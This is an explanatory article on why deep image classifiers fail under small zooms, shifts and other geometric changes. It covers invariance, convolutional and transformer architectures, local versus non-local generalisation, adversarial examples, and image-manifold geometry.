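# Non-local generalisation in deep networks: why image classifiers fail under zooming and other small geometric changes

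## Images, classifiers and geometric transformations

An image classifier is a program that names what a digital picture shows. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) found that widely used classifiers can give a different name when the picture is enlarged by a single pixel, for instance from 100 by 100 to 101 by 101, although people cannot tell the two versions apart.

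The programs in that test were neural networks, which contain millions of adjustable numbers (weights) that are set by training on labelled examples. Newer systems have the same weakness. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, tested models that answer questions about pictures. GPT-4o changed its answer on 19% of the pictures under at least one sideways shift of 16 pixels or less. Lin, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Right, Answering Wrong*, give an example in which making the picture one pixel taller or shorter changes MiniCPM-V-4.5's answer from the correct "24" to "1". Part of the cause is specific to such models, because the change in height alters how the software cuts the picture into tiles before the network processes it.

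### Pictures as points

A computer stores a grey picture as a grid of whole numbers, one per pixel, from 0 for black to 255 for white. A colour picture has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. Reading the grid row by row turns it into a list. *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a Stanford lecture (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026), uses a toy picture of four pixels, which becomes the list (56, 231, 24, 2). This list is a point in a four-dimensional space, just as a pair of numbers is a point on a map. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and one of 224 by 224, the input size of many networks, is a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions. Nearly all points in this space, called pixel space, look like the static on an untuned television, and photographs occupy a tiny part of it.

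A classifier is a function *f* that assigns one of *k* labels to every point of pixel space, including points that look like static. In practice, a network computes a score for each label and outputs the label with the highest score. Training adjusts the network's weights until *f* gives the right labels on a collection of labelled pictures, the training set. A separate collection not used in training, the test set, shows how well the classifier does on new pictures. CIFAR-10, a standard small collection, has 50,000 training pictures and 10,000 test pictures in ten classes.

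The training and test sets normally come from the same source. The training distribution is the probability distribution of pictures from that source. It covers how often a dog or a truck appears, and also how large the dog usually is, where in the frame it stands and which way up it is. A high test score is therefore good evidence that the classifier works on pictures of the usual kind. If the dogs in both sets nearly fill the frame, the score is no evidence that the classifier can recognise dogs that appear small.

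The pixel distance between two pictures *x* and *x′* is the straight-line distance between their points:

d(x, x′) = √( Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² )

This sum grows with the size of the picture, so it is often easier to divide it by the number of pixel values before taking the root, as *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) does. The result is the root-mean-square difference per pixel. With values scaled from 0 to 1, brightening every pixel by 0.1 gives a difference of 0.1. Turning one pixel in a hundred from black to white gives the same difference, although the two changes look nothing alike.

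Li and colleagues make the same point with a portrait and three altered copies: one with parts covered up, one shifted by a single pixel, and one tinted. All three are the same pixel distance from the original. The distance formula compares each pixel only with the pixel at the same position in the other picture. Scrambling the pixels of both pictures by the same rule does not change the distance between them, so it carries no information about which pixels are neighbours, which is what geometry depends on.

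### Translation, rotation and zoom

A geometric transformation moves the content of a picture without recolouring it. To write one down, treat the picture as a function x(u) that gives the brightness at position u, measured from the centre of the frame. The transformed picture Tx takes its value at each position from some other position in the original:

- Translation by an offset t: (Tx)(u) = x(u − t)
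- Rotation by an angle θ: (Tx)(u) = x(R(−θ)u), where R(−θ) turns a position about the centre by −θ
- Zoom by a factor s: (Tx)(u) = x(u/s), so that s = 1.01 enlarges the content by one per cent

To move a picture three columns to the right, a program has to fill column 10 with what was in column 7, so it subtracts three from each column number to find the pixel to copy. *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) gives the general rule as (g.x)(u) = x(g⁻¹u), where x is the picture, u is a position, and the map g on positions acts on the picture through its inverse. In *Spatial Transformer Networks*, Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues (2015) write any combination of translation, rotation and zoom as a single formula with six parameters, called an affine map.

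Real pictures add two complications. First, the frame has edges, so a shift to the right pushes some columns out and leaves a gap on the left. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, distinguish the cyclic shift, in which the lost columns reappear on the other side, from the realistic shift, in which new scenery enters as it does when a camera turns slightly. Second, objects have depth. When a bus turns away from the camera, its rear comes into view. Rearranging the pixels in the first photograph could not produce that view, so such a change of pose has no formula of the kind above.

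Zooming is also difficult because pixel values exist only at whole-number positions. Suppose a single row of pixels, numbered from 0 at the left, is enlarged by a factor of 1.1 from that end. Pixel 5 of the new row corresponds to position 5/1.1 ≈ 4.55 of the old one, where there is no pixel. The program must make up a value from the neighbouring pixels, which is called interpolation. The crudest method copies the nearest pixel. Linear interpolation mixes the two neighbours, giving more weight to the closer one. If old pixel 4 is black (0) and old pixel 5 is white (255), the mixture is about 139, a mid-grey that was not in the original edge.

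The procedure is the same in two dimensions, but with more neighbours. As Shocher (2026) describes it in *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling*, the software projects each output pixel back into the input and takes a weighted sum of the pixels around that spot. Reducing an image to half size twice generally gives a slightly different result from reducing it to a quarter in one step, so the formulas hold only approximately for digital images. A shift by a whole number of pixels does not have this problem, because every new position lands on an old pixel.

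### Invariance, equivariance and orbits

A classifier is invariant to a transformation T if transforming the picture leaves the answer as it was:

f(Tx) = f(x)

Invariance is different from accuracy. A program that labels every image "cat" is invariant to every transformation. A classifier should give the right label and keep giving it when the image is transformed.

Other tasks need the output to move along with the input. If the job is to mark which pixels belong to the dog, a shifted picture should yield a shifted outline. This is equivariance:

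f(Tx) = T′f(x)

Here T′ is a transformation of the output that matches T, though it need not resemble T. For example, if a network returns the coordinates of a ball and T shifts the picture three columns to the right, T changes thousands of pixel values, but T′ only adds three to one coordinate. The same formula applies to any internal stage of a network if f is the computation up to that stage.

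Invariance is the special case in which T′ does nothing. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, point out that the formula alone is easy to satisfy. If f loses no information, some T′ always exists, because one can undo f, transform the picture and apply f again. Equivariance becomes interesting when T′ is simple, such as a shift or a linear map, and the same T′ works for all pictures.

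The orbit of a picture is the set of all its versions under a family of transformations. If we ignore the graininess of pixels, the orbit under zoom is a curve in pixel space, with one point for each degree of enlargement. Translation, rotation and zoom together have four parameters (two for the offset, one for the angle and one for the zoom factor), so the orbit under all three is a four-dimensional surface in the 150,528-dimensional pixel space. An invariant classifier gives every picture in an orbit the same label.

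The right family of transformations depends on the task. Turning a handwritten 6 upside down makes it a 9, and *Geometric Deep Learning* gives the example of road signs, whose meaning a mirror reflection can change. Even requiring invariance only to small transformations can be too strict, because small ones add up. If f kept its answer under a one per cent zoom of every possible picture, it would also keep it under seventy such zooms in a row, which double the size, and under further zooms until the frame held only a patch of fur. For deformations that can add up like this, *Geometric Deep Learning* therefore replaces exact invariance with the requirement that the output change by no more than a fixed multiple of the size of the deformation.

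### Convolutional networks

The simplest kind of neural network connects every pixel to every unit of the next layer and has no built-in information about which pixels are adjacent. A convolutional network builds some of this information into its connections. It uses filters (or kernels), which are small grids of weights, often three by three. The network places a filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, adds the products, then moves the filter one pixel and repeats. The resulting grid of sums is called a feature map.

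Princeton's *Convolutional Nets*, a chapter of lecture notes, describes a filter that detects vertical edges. Each of its three rows has the weights 1, 0 and −1. The products cancel over an evenly coloured area, so the result is 0. If the left column covers pixels of brightness 200 and the right column covers pixels of brightness 50, the result is 3 × 200 − 3 × 50 = 450. The feature map therefore shows where such edges lie. In a real network, training sets the weights. Each layer has many filters, followed by a simple non-linear step that commonly replaces negative results with zero. The next layer runs its own filters over the feature maps, so later layers can respond to combinations of edges, then to parts of objects.

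Convolution applies the same filter at every position, so shifting the image shifts the feature map by the same amount, apart from effects at the border. This property is called translation equivariance.

Most networks also shrink their feature maps to save computation. One method is to increase the stride, so that the filter moves two pixels at a time instead of one. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, note that this is a form of subsampling, equivalent to computing every position and keeping every second one. Another method is pooling, which replaces each small window of a feature map, say two by two, with its maximum or average. Maximum pooling discards the exact position of the strongest response in the window, which gives a little tolerance to small shifts.

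The receptive field of a unit is the region of the input image that can affect its value. In a network with three-by-three filters, the receptive field is three pixels wide in the first layer and five in the second, or seven if the first layer has a stride of two. After dozens of layers it may span the whole image. Many networks then use global average pooling, which reduces each feature map to one number, and a last layer turns those numbers into scores for the labels.

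Equivariant layers followed by an average over all positions would make a classifier invariant to translation if there were no subsampling in between.

### Vision transformers

The vision transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, has far less geometry built in. It cuts the picture into non-overlapping square patches, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16. The network flattens each patch into a list of 768 numbers, maps that list to a vector, and adds a position code, which is a second vector that depends only on the patch's place in the sequence. Without these codes, the network would have no information about the patches' order.

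The layers that follow use attention. For each patch, the network computes a weight for every patch in the picture, based on the contents of both, and uses these weights to mix information from all of them into that patch's vector. Distant patches can therefore influence each other from the first layer, whereas a small convolutional filter combines information only from neighbouring positions. An extra vector, the class token, collects information in the same way, and the network predicts the label from the token's final state.

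The position codes are also learned, and at the start of training they hold no information about which patch lies above or beside which. The network has to learn all such relations from examples, which takes more data. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that with the 1.3 million training pictures of the ImageNet collection, their transformers were a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size, and matched or overtook them only with 14 to 300 million pictures. Cutting a picture into patches also fails to preserve small shifts. Moving the picture by 16 pixels moves each patch's content into the neighbouring patch, but moving it by one pixel changes the content of practically every patch.

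A network has to learn from its training images any invariance that its architecture does not guarantee. The usual way to encourage this is data augmentation, which means training on shifted, resized or cropped copies of the images with their original labels. Invariance guaranteed by the architecture would hold for every possible image, even random noise, whereas learned invariance may hold only for images that resemble the training examples.

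Researchers are still working out how much each contributes. *Image-Scale Robustness and Visual Recognition Performance* (2026) compares 20 pretrained classifiers from seven convolutional and transformer families to test whether tolerance to shrunken images is related to accuracy, number of weights or design. The wider question is which of these transformations a trained network handles, for which images, and why.

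## Local smoothness and non-local generalisation

A training set occupies a tiny part of pixel space, so every learning method needs some assumption about how to label the rest. The most common assumption is that pictures close together have the same label. In 2005 Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux, in *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines*, called this the smoothness prior. It is a preference, before any data come in, for functions *f* such that

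f(x) ≈ f(y) whenever x ≈ y

A classifier outputs a label rather than a number, so for a classifier the approximate equality becomes exact. Around a picture x there is some radius ε within which every picture gets the same label as x:

f(x′) = f(x) for all x′ with d(x, x′) < ε

No classifier that uses more than one label can satisfy this condition at every point with the same ε, because two pictures on opposite sides of a class boundary can be arbitrarily close. The working assumption is that the condition holds around the pictures cameras produce, and that the boundaries run through the emptier space between them.

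### Classifiers that rely on closeness

The nearest-neighbour classifier applies the smoothness prior directly. It stores the training pictures and gives a new picture the label of the stored picture closest to it in pixel distance. Each training picture therefore determines the label of every picture that is closer to it than to any other training picture.

A Gaussian-kernel classifier combines all the examples, with weights that fall off with distance. For two classes, written +1 and −1, it computes

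f(x) = b + Σᵢ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ), where K(x, xᵢ) = exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / σ²)

and outputs the sign of f(x). Here ‖x − xᵢ‖ is the pixel distance to the training picture xᵢ. Training sets the coefficients αᵢ and the constant b, and the width σ controls how far the influence of each example reaches. At a distance of σ the kernel K is 0.37, at 2σ it is 0.018, and at 3σ it is about 0.0001. Unless the coefficients are huge, a picture several widths away from every example simply gets the sign of b, whatever it shows. Support vector machines, a leading method of the early 2000s, often take this form.

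Both classifiers work well when pixel distance reflects how similar the pictures' content is, but often it doesn't, as the portrait and its three altered copies illustrate. The review *Representation Learning* (2012) notes that kernel machines depend on someone defining a suitable measure of similarity beforehand. With good features in place of raw pixels, a Gaussian kernel could treat two views of a dog as similar even if they are far apart in pixel space. So whether a method generalises locally depends on how distance is measured, and Bengio's argument concerns distance in the raw input.

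### Why closeness runs out

The correct label can change many times across pixel space. A handwritten 4 remains a 4 when someone turns or shrinks it, but the new version may overlap so little with the old one that a 9 in the original position is closer to the old one in pixel distance. The 4s then occupy many separate regions, with other digits in between. *Representation Learning* calls these ups and downs of the target function "wrinkles", and warns that their number may grow exponentially with the number of interacting factors. For example, an object that can appear in ten distinguishable sizes, ten positions, ten angles and ten kinds of lighting has 10,000 possible appearances, and a fifth factor with ten values raises that to 100,000.

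The next premise is that a local learner needs examples for each variation. Bengio and colleagues prove a version of this for Gaussian kernels along straight lines. They start from Schmitt's 2002 theorem that a function of one variable made up of a constant plus *k* Gaussians of equal width has at most 2*k* zeros. Their corollary extends this to any number of dimensions. If f must change sign at least 2*k* times along some straight line to reach a given error level, the kernel machine needs at least *k* non-zero coefficients αᵢ. Each coefficient belongs to its own training example, so the machine needs at least *k* examples.

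The one-dimensional result extends to many dimensions. Let *t* be the position along any straight line through pixel space. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from a point on the line to the training picture xᵢ is (t − tᵢ)² + hᵢ², where tᵢ is the position of the point on the line closest to xᵢ and hᵢ is the distance from xᵢ to the line. The factor exp(−hᵢ²/σ²) is the same all along the line, so it can go into that Gaussian's coefficient. This leaves a constant plus at most *k* one-dimensional Gaussians, so Schmitt's limit applies.

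For example, the function f(x) = −0.5 + exp(−x²) has one Gaussian. It is positive between about −0.83 and 0.83 and negative elsewhere, so it changes sign twice, the most that one Gaussian allows. If the correct labels form 101 stripes along a line, alternating between A and B, there are 100 changes of sign, so a Gaussian-kernel classifier needs at least 50 examples to reproduce them. A learner that allowed for periodic patterns would only need to find the width of the stripes and where they start, which a few well-placed examples could determine. If the pattern continued, the learner would also correctly label the thousandth stripe, which is far from anything in its training set. No learner could do this if the labels were random.

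Unlabelled pictures do not remove the limit. Some methods link neighbouring examples in a graph and spread the known labels along the links. Bengio and colleagues prove that these methods cannot produce more separate regions of constant label than there are labelled examples.

Their most extreme case is parity, the rule that labels a string of *d* zeros and ones by whether it contains an even number of ones. Changing any single digit changes the label, so if a nearest-neighbour classifier has stored every string except one, all the closest neighbours of the missing string have the wrong label. A kernel machine that uses Gaussians of a fixed width centred on the strings needs at least 2^(d−1) of them, or 524,288 for 20 digits. If the Gaussians can be centred anywhere, d + 1 are enough.

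The theorems show that a local learner needs more examples when the function it must learn varies more, but they do not establish how closely image recognition resembles stripes or parity. That depends on how much variation there is in real images, which is an empirical question. A straight line between two photographs is a cross-fade, and Bengio and colleagues do not measure how often the correct label changes along one. Zooming a picture traces a curve rather than a straight line, so the corollary does not cover it.

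The same paper gives a standard estimate that, for a wide class of kernel methods, error falls with the number of examples *n* roughly as n^(−4/(4+d)), so a problem that takes 100 examples in one dimension takes 100^((4+d)/5) in *d* dimensions. The relevant *d* is the dimension of the surface on which the data lie, which can be far below the number of pixel values. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimate it at about 20 for a class of CIFAR-10 pictures, which have 3,072 pixel values each. With d = 20, the formula gives about four billion examples. This figure is only rough, because the formula describes a general case and real classes may be easier.

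### How a network can be right where it has no examples

The last premise is that deep networks reuse features. Suppose the training set contains red cars, blue cars and red trucks, but no blue trucks. A picture of a blue truck may well be closest in pixel distance to a picture of a blue car. A network with one feature for colour and another for shape can learn from the cars that colour is irrelevant, and from the red trucks what shape trucks have. It then labels the blue truck correctly, even though no training picture of a truck is close to it in pixel distance.

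The saving in training examples grows quickly with the number of features. Twenty yes-or-no features have more than a million combinations, and a local learner would need an example near each one. A network can instead learn each feature from all the examples in which it occurs, whatever the values of the other nineteen. Networks with several layers can increase this saving by building features out of simpler ones.

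Bengio and colleagues argue that a broad preference for simple rules can be enough to learn a function with so many variations, even without detailed knowledge of the task. The sine function and parity can both have arbitrarily many variations, but a short computer program can describe either of them, so a learner that favoured short programs would find them from few examples.

Later theory suggests that deep networks have roughly this kind of preference. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) contrasts them with Gaussian kernels, which favour functions that are continuous over short distances. According to *Deep Neural Networks Learn Non-Smooth Functions Effectively* (2018), kernel methods already learn smooth functions at the best possible rate, so smoothness alone cannot explain the success of deep networks. The paper proves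 that deep networks have an advantage on functions that are smooth in pieces but may jump where the pieces meet, as a classifier's output does at the boundary between classes.

Convolution can also reduce how smooth a function must be to be learned efficiently. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes a result by Bietti that kernels which treat all directions in pixel space alike can learn efficiently only if the target function is very smooth, and that this requirement becomes stricter as the number of pixel values rises. With convolution, when the target depends on small patches of the picture, the requirement depends on the size of the filter instead. A three-by-three filter on a colour picture covers 27 values, while the whole picture has 150,528.

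These results give reason to expect non-local generalisation when the task has a regularity the network can learn, but they do not guarantee that it will learn the right one. The three kinds of picture in the example also fit the rule "a truck is a truck-shaped thing that is red", so the network could learn that rule instead.

### The test near the training examples

In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues took up Bengio's argument, writing that the layers of a deep network encode a "non-local generalization prior". This prior lets the network give a label appreciable probability in regions with no training example nearby. Their example was one object photographed from different viewpoints. The photographs are relatively far apart in pixel space, yet they share a label and much of their statistical structure. Szegedy and colleagues also pointed out a tacit assumption in such arguments that local generalisation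 works, meaning that a small enough change to a training picture leaves the network's answer correct.

To test it, they took a picture x and a wrong label *l*, and looked for the smallest change *r* that would produce that label:

minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel value of x + r between 0 and 1

This problem is too hard to solve exactly for a deep network, so they minimised c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l) instead. The loss is high when the network gives *l* a low probability, and the constant *c* controls the penalty for changing the picture. The procedure resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the optimiser adjusts the pixel values.

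Szegedy and colleagues found such a change for every picture they tried, in every network they studied, and called the altered pictures adversarial examples. For AlexNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, the average distortion over 64 randomly chosen pictures was 0.0065 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 1.7 brightness steps out of 255. The altered pictures were hard to tell from the originals, yet AlexNet labelled them "ostrich".

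Random noise does far less damage than changes tailored to the network. On MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits, tailored changes averaging 0.058 made a network with two hidden layers misclassify every training picture. Random noise of 0.1 caused no errors in the same network, and noise of 0.3 caused 5%. In a similar test with noise of 1.0, about half of the answers were still correct, although people could hardly read the digits.

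The tailored changes also carried over to other networks, though less strongly than short accounts of the paper suggest. The researchers split the 60,000 MNIST training pictures into halves and trained networks of the same design on each. When pictures were changed to fool one network, the other misclassified 5.9% of them, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When the researchers enlarged the changes from about 0.06 to 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise. Networks with no training pictures in common therefore share some of the same weakness.

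*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation that needs only one linear unit, which computes w·x, the sum of the pixel values, each multiplied by its weight. If each of the *n* pixel values changes by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight, the sum grows by εmn, where *m* is the average absolute value of the weights. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel, and with weights of equal size the sum typically changes by only εm√n. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, n = 150,528 and √n is about 388, so the tailored change has about 388 times the effect of the random one, although both change each pixel value by the same amount.

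This explanation also changed researchers' view of where adversarial examples lie. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that they might sit in tiny pockets spread densely through pixel space, like the rational numbers among the reals. Goodfellow and colleagues moved pictures further and further in a damaging direction and found long unbroken stretches of wrong answers. Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, tried to knock pictures out of the supposed pockets by adding noise or blur. This recovered some correct answers but left far more errors than on clean pictures, and they concluded that the blind spots are relatively large.

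### Representing, finding and staying stable

Discussions of non-local generalisation often confuse three claims, although the evidence for them differs: that a network can represent a rule that holds far from its examples, that training finds the right rule, and that the network is stable close to its examples.

Few would dispute that a network can represent such a rule. Goodfellow and colleagues point to the universal approximation theorem, by which a network with one hidden layer and enough units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes. But the theorem covers bad rules as well as good ones, and, as they note, it does not guarantee that a training algorithm will find a function with the desired properties.

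Adversarial examples show that stability fails in the worst case, but it largely holds in the average case. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a review by Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), reports that the nearest class boundary is relatively far from a typical image in most random directions and very close only in certain directions.

A network can also be stable without generalising non-locally. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a shallow network of units that respond only near a stored point, much like the Gaussian kernel. It was wrong on 55.4% of adversarial MNIST digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. A more conventional network was wrong on 89.4% of its adversarial digits, with 97.6% confidence. But the local units were not invariant to any significant transformation, so they generalised poorly.

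Gu and Rigazio therefore framed the problem as how to restore local generalisation in pixel space while keeping the non-local generalisation of deep networks. They added a training penalty that discourages each layer from reacting strongly to small changes in its input. Attackers could still fool a small convolutional network trained this way on MNIST every time, but the average distortion they needed rose slightly, from 0.095 to 0.106. The network's error on clean digits also rose, from 0.9% to 1.2%.

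Whether training finds the right rule is a separate question. When a classifier recognises a dog at one size but not at another, it has learned a rule that does not hold along the whole orbit. This failure may not show up on the test set. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues observe that several classifiers may fit the training data and also do well on new pictures from the same source, while relying on different information. The two rules for trucks differ only on trucks that are not red, so they give the same results on a test set without such trucks.

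A zoom differs from an adversarial change in two ways. It isn't found by searching for changes that fool a particular network, and it is usually much larger in pixel distance, because it moves edges onto different pixels. Under a common robustness standard, a network must keep its answer when no pixel value changes by more than 8 steps out of 255. A slight zoom of a detailed photograph exceeds that limit at almost any sharp edge, so a network could fully meet the standard and still fail when the picture is enlarged. Tests that try many shifts and count a failure if any of them changes the answer fall between the two cases, because they involve a search, but over a few dozen positions rather than every pixel value.

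### The dispute over causes

More than a decade after the discovery of adversarial examples, there is still no widely accepted explanation for them (Gorton and Lewis, 2025). In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis suggest that the cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features then have to overlap, so activating one slightly activates others. An attacker can change many unrelated features, each by a negligible amount, until the overlaps add up to a large change in the one that matters.

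When Gorton and Lewis raised or lowered superposition in small artificial networks, vulnerability broadly rose or fell with it. Training on adversarial examples also reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could test only whether this training reduced superposition, and only with an indirect measure. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) calculated the best possible attack on small networks from the overlaps between their features, and found that actual attacks matched it closely. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

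Salvatore and colleagues study the set of inputs that a network assigns to one class with more than 90% confidence. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, they estimate that this set extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, and samples from it look like noise. A set with so many dimensions passes close to almost every picture, including pictures of other classes. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had sets of lower dimension. This correlation doesn't show that lower dimension causes robustness, and even the robust networks' sets had far more than the 20 or so dimensions of natural pictures. One of the most robust networks classified only 71% of test pictures correctly under attacks that changed each pixel value by up to 8 levels.

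Both accounts mainly concern stability. Ilyas and colleagues proposed an older account in 2019 that also addresses which rule training finds. They argued that pictures contain faint patterns that predict the label, although people do not notice them and a small change can reverse them. Networks learn these non-robust features because they are useful. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the main experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They altered pictures so that a network misclassified them, relabelled each picture with the network's wrong answer, and trained a new network on the result. Every label looked wrong to a person, but the new network did well above chance on ordinary test pictures, so the alterations must have carried real information about the classes.

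Crawford and colleagues also found adversarial examples that this theory does not cover. They made some that fooled one network but not others trained in the same way, then applied the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes used in training. After these changes, the network classified about 86% of the pictures correctly. Ordinary adversarial examples kept the wrong label 95% of the time, as expected if they exploit patterns that the network learned to recognise across such changes.

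Non-robust features can also cause mistakes when there is no attacker. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unmodified test photographs on which standard networks do worse than networks trained to resist attacks, and traces the errors to these features. The standard network has learned a pattern that predicts the right label for most photographs from the training distribution but the wrong label for these.

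## Why a small zoom is a large change in pixel values

A zoom moves every point of a picture outwards from the centre. If the factor is s, a point at distance r from the centre ends up at distance sr, so it has moved by

(s − 1)r

With s = 1.05, a point 20 pixels from the centre moves by one pixel, and a point 100 pixels out moves by five. The effect on the pixel values depends on the picture, and zooming into a cloudless sky barely changes them.

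A five per cent zoom greatly changes a picture of vertical black and white stripes, each five pixels wide. At 100 pixels to the left or right of the centre, the zoom moves the stripes by five pixels, the width of one stripe, so black now lies where white was. Closer to the centre, the stripes move less and overlap better with the originals. Across the width of a 224-pixel picture, a little over half of the pixels flip between black and white. Sliding the original stripes sideways by a random amount would flip half of them on average, so in pixel distance the enlarged picture is no closer to the original than a randomly shifted one. With stripes five times as wide, the same zoom would flip only about 11% of the pixels.

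### A disc that grows by one per cent

Few photographs consist of fine stripes, but nearly all contain edges. The simplest picture with an edge is a black disc of radius R on a white background. If a zoom enlarges it by a fraction δ, the disc gains a thin ring with an area of

πR²(1 + δ)² − πR² ≈ 2πR²δ

Every pixel in the ring goes from white to black, the largest possible change. On a scale from 0 to 1, each of these pixels adds 1 to the sum of squared differences, so the pixel distance is √(2πR²δ). In a picture of N pixels, the root-mean-square difference is √(2πR²δ/N).

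A one per cent zoom moves the edge of a disc of radius 50 pixels by only half a pixel. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, this changes about 157 of the 50,176 pixels and gives a root-mean-square difference of about 0.056, roughly the same as brightening the whole picture by 14 steps out of 255. That difference is nearly nine times the average distortion of 0.0065 with which Szegedy and colleagues fooled AlexNet.

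This calculation treats each pixel as either black or white, which exaggerates the change. Cameras and zoom software usually give edge pixels an intermediate grey. If the grey matches the share of the pixel that the disc covers, the difference falls to about 0.036, still more than five times the adversarial distortion. Edges in photographs also tend to have less contrast, and an edge with a quarter of the contrast adds a sixteenth as much to the sum of squares. But a detailed photograph has far more edge than the 314 pixels around this disc.

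The distance is proportional to the square root of the zoom δ. Quadrupling the zoom to four per cent therefore only doubles the distance, to about 0.112, and dividing the zoom by 100 divides the distance by only 10. The distance per unit of zoom grows without limit as the zoom shrinks, so a graph of distance against zoom is vertical at zero.

This steepness weakens any guarantee based on pixel distance. Suppose a classifier's score can change by at most a fixed multiple of the pixel distance. Halving the largest change a zoom could cause would then require a zoom four times smaller.

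On a pixel grid with grey edges, the graph is not quite vertical at the start. The distance grows roughly in proportion to the zoom until the edge has moved by about one pixel, which for this disc takes a zoom of two per cent. After that, it grows with the square root of the zoom. At a higher resolution, this change happens at a smaller zoom. If the same scene fills 448 by 448 pixels, a one per cent zoom gives a distance of about 0.046 instead of 0.036.

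### Orbits that never straighten out

*Image manifolds which are isometric to Euclidean space* (Donoho and Grimes, 2005) studies this behaviour using pictures defined on a continuous plane, to avoid the effects of pixelation. An image manifold is like an orbit, but the family of pictures may also come from changes of pose.

The main example is a black disc that slides across a white background. The distance between two such pictures is the square root of the area covered by exactly one of the two discs, and for small shifts it is proportional to the square root of the shift. By a general theorem, the translations of any image with edges form a manifold that is continuous but not differentiable, and paths in it have infinite length. However far one magnifies these paths, they never look straight, as a differentiable curve eventually would, and they lack a definite direction at each point.

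If the growing disc's one per cent zoom is divided into 100 equal steps, each step blackens a separate thin ring. The ring has about a hundredth of the area blackened by the whole zoom, so the step covers about a tenth of the total pixel distance. The 100 steps together are therefore about ten times as long as the straight line from start to finish, and 10,000 steps would be about a hundred times as long. Because the rings do not overlap, each step is at right angles to all the earlier ones, so the curve keeps turning into new dimensions.

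*The Multiscale Structure of Non-Differentiable Image Manifolds* (Wakin, Donoho and colleagues, 2005) showed that blurring the images makes the manifold differentiable, but choosing a different parameter does not. A blurred edge is a ramp from dark to light, and moving a ramp slightly changes the pixel values in proportion to the movement. After a Gaussian blur of width σ, the manifold has a tangent plane at each point, which contains the directions in which the picture starts to change.

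However, the tangent plane depends on the blur. For the sliding disc, Wakin and colleagues calculated that each halving of a small σ turns the plane by about 26.6 degrees. On a pixel grid, this continues down to the finest scale. At a fixed σ, the plane also turns as the disc moves, by an angle that depends on how far the disc moves relative to σ. A straight-line approximation is therefore good only for movements that are small compared with the blur.

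Blurring does not remove the kinks that appear when an edge enters or leaves view. The tangent direction jumps by 45 degrees when the leading edge of a sliding square reaches the border of the frame. Enlarging a photograph also pushes edges out of the frame, so the orbit under zoom should have similar kinks.

Zooming by a factor s is simple to describe as movement, because each point at distance r from the centre moves (s − 1)r outwards, whatever the picture shows. *A Theory for Optical flow-based Transport on Image Manifolds* (2011) therefore proposes replacing straight lines in pixel space with optical flow, which records where each part of the picture moves.

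### Whether pixel distance is the wrong measure

One could object that this only shows that pixel distance is a poor measure of similarity between images. Under a more sensible one, recognising a disc that is one per cent larger would be local generalisation.

The objection is right that straight-line distance in pixel space is a poor measure, and Donoho and Grimes constructed a better one. They blur the images, measure the distance between them along the manifold, and divide it by the length of a fixed reference path. As the blur shrinks to zero, both lengths grow without bound, but their ratio converges. For the sliding disc, the limit is exactly proportional to the distance between the disc's two positions.

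They also tried a practical version on 100 pictures of a disc, each 64 by 64 pixels. They used Isomap, an existing program that estimates distances along a manifold by adding up short steps between pictures that are close in pixel distance. It recovered the positions of the discs almost perfectly, and the noticeable errors tended to occur where there were few pictures.

But hopping only works with examples all along the orbit. If a training set shows an object at only one size, no chain of intermediate pictures leads to the same object at half the size. Someone then has to use knowledge of geometry to build in the better measure, or the network has to learn it from other objects.

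### Tangent distance

*Transformation invariance in pattern recognition* (Simard, Le Cun and colleagues, 1998) describes a way to build invariance into the recognition of handwritten digits. Ideally, a program would find the smallest distance between any transformed version of one digit and any transformed version of the other. This search is slow and easily gets stuck at a local minimum. It would also treat a 6 and a 9 as identical, because rotating one gives the other.

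Tangent distance replaces each orbit with its tangent plane. For a zoom by s = 1 + δ, the approximation is

x(u/s) ≈ x(u) + δT(u), with T(u) = −u · ∇x(u)

Here ∇x(u) is the slope of the brightness at position u, measured from the centre. The list of values T is the tangent vector for zoom. Its entries are large where a steep edge lies far from the centre and faces towards or away from it. Shifts and rotations have tangent vectors of their own. If the columns of the matrix Lₓ are the tangent vectors of picture x, and those of L_y belong to picture y, the tangent distance is

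D(x, y) = min over a, b of ‖(x + Lₓa) − (y + L_y b)‖

The lists of numbers a and b control how far each picture moves along its tangent plane. Finding the best values is a least-squares problem, which a computer can solve directly.

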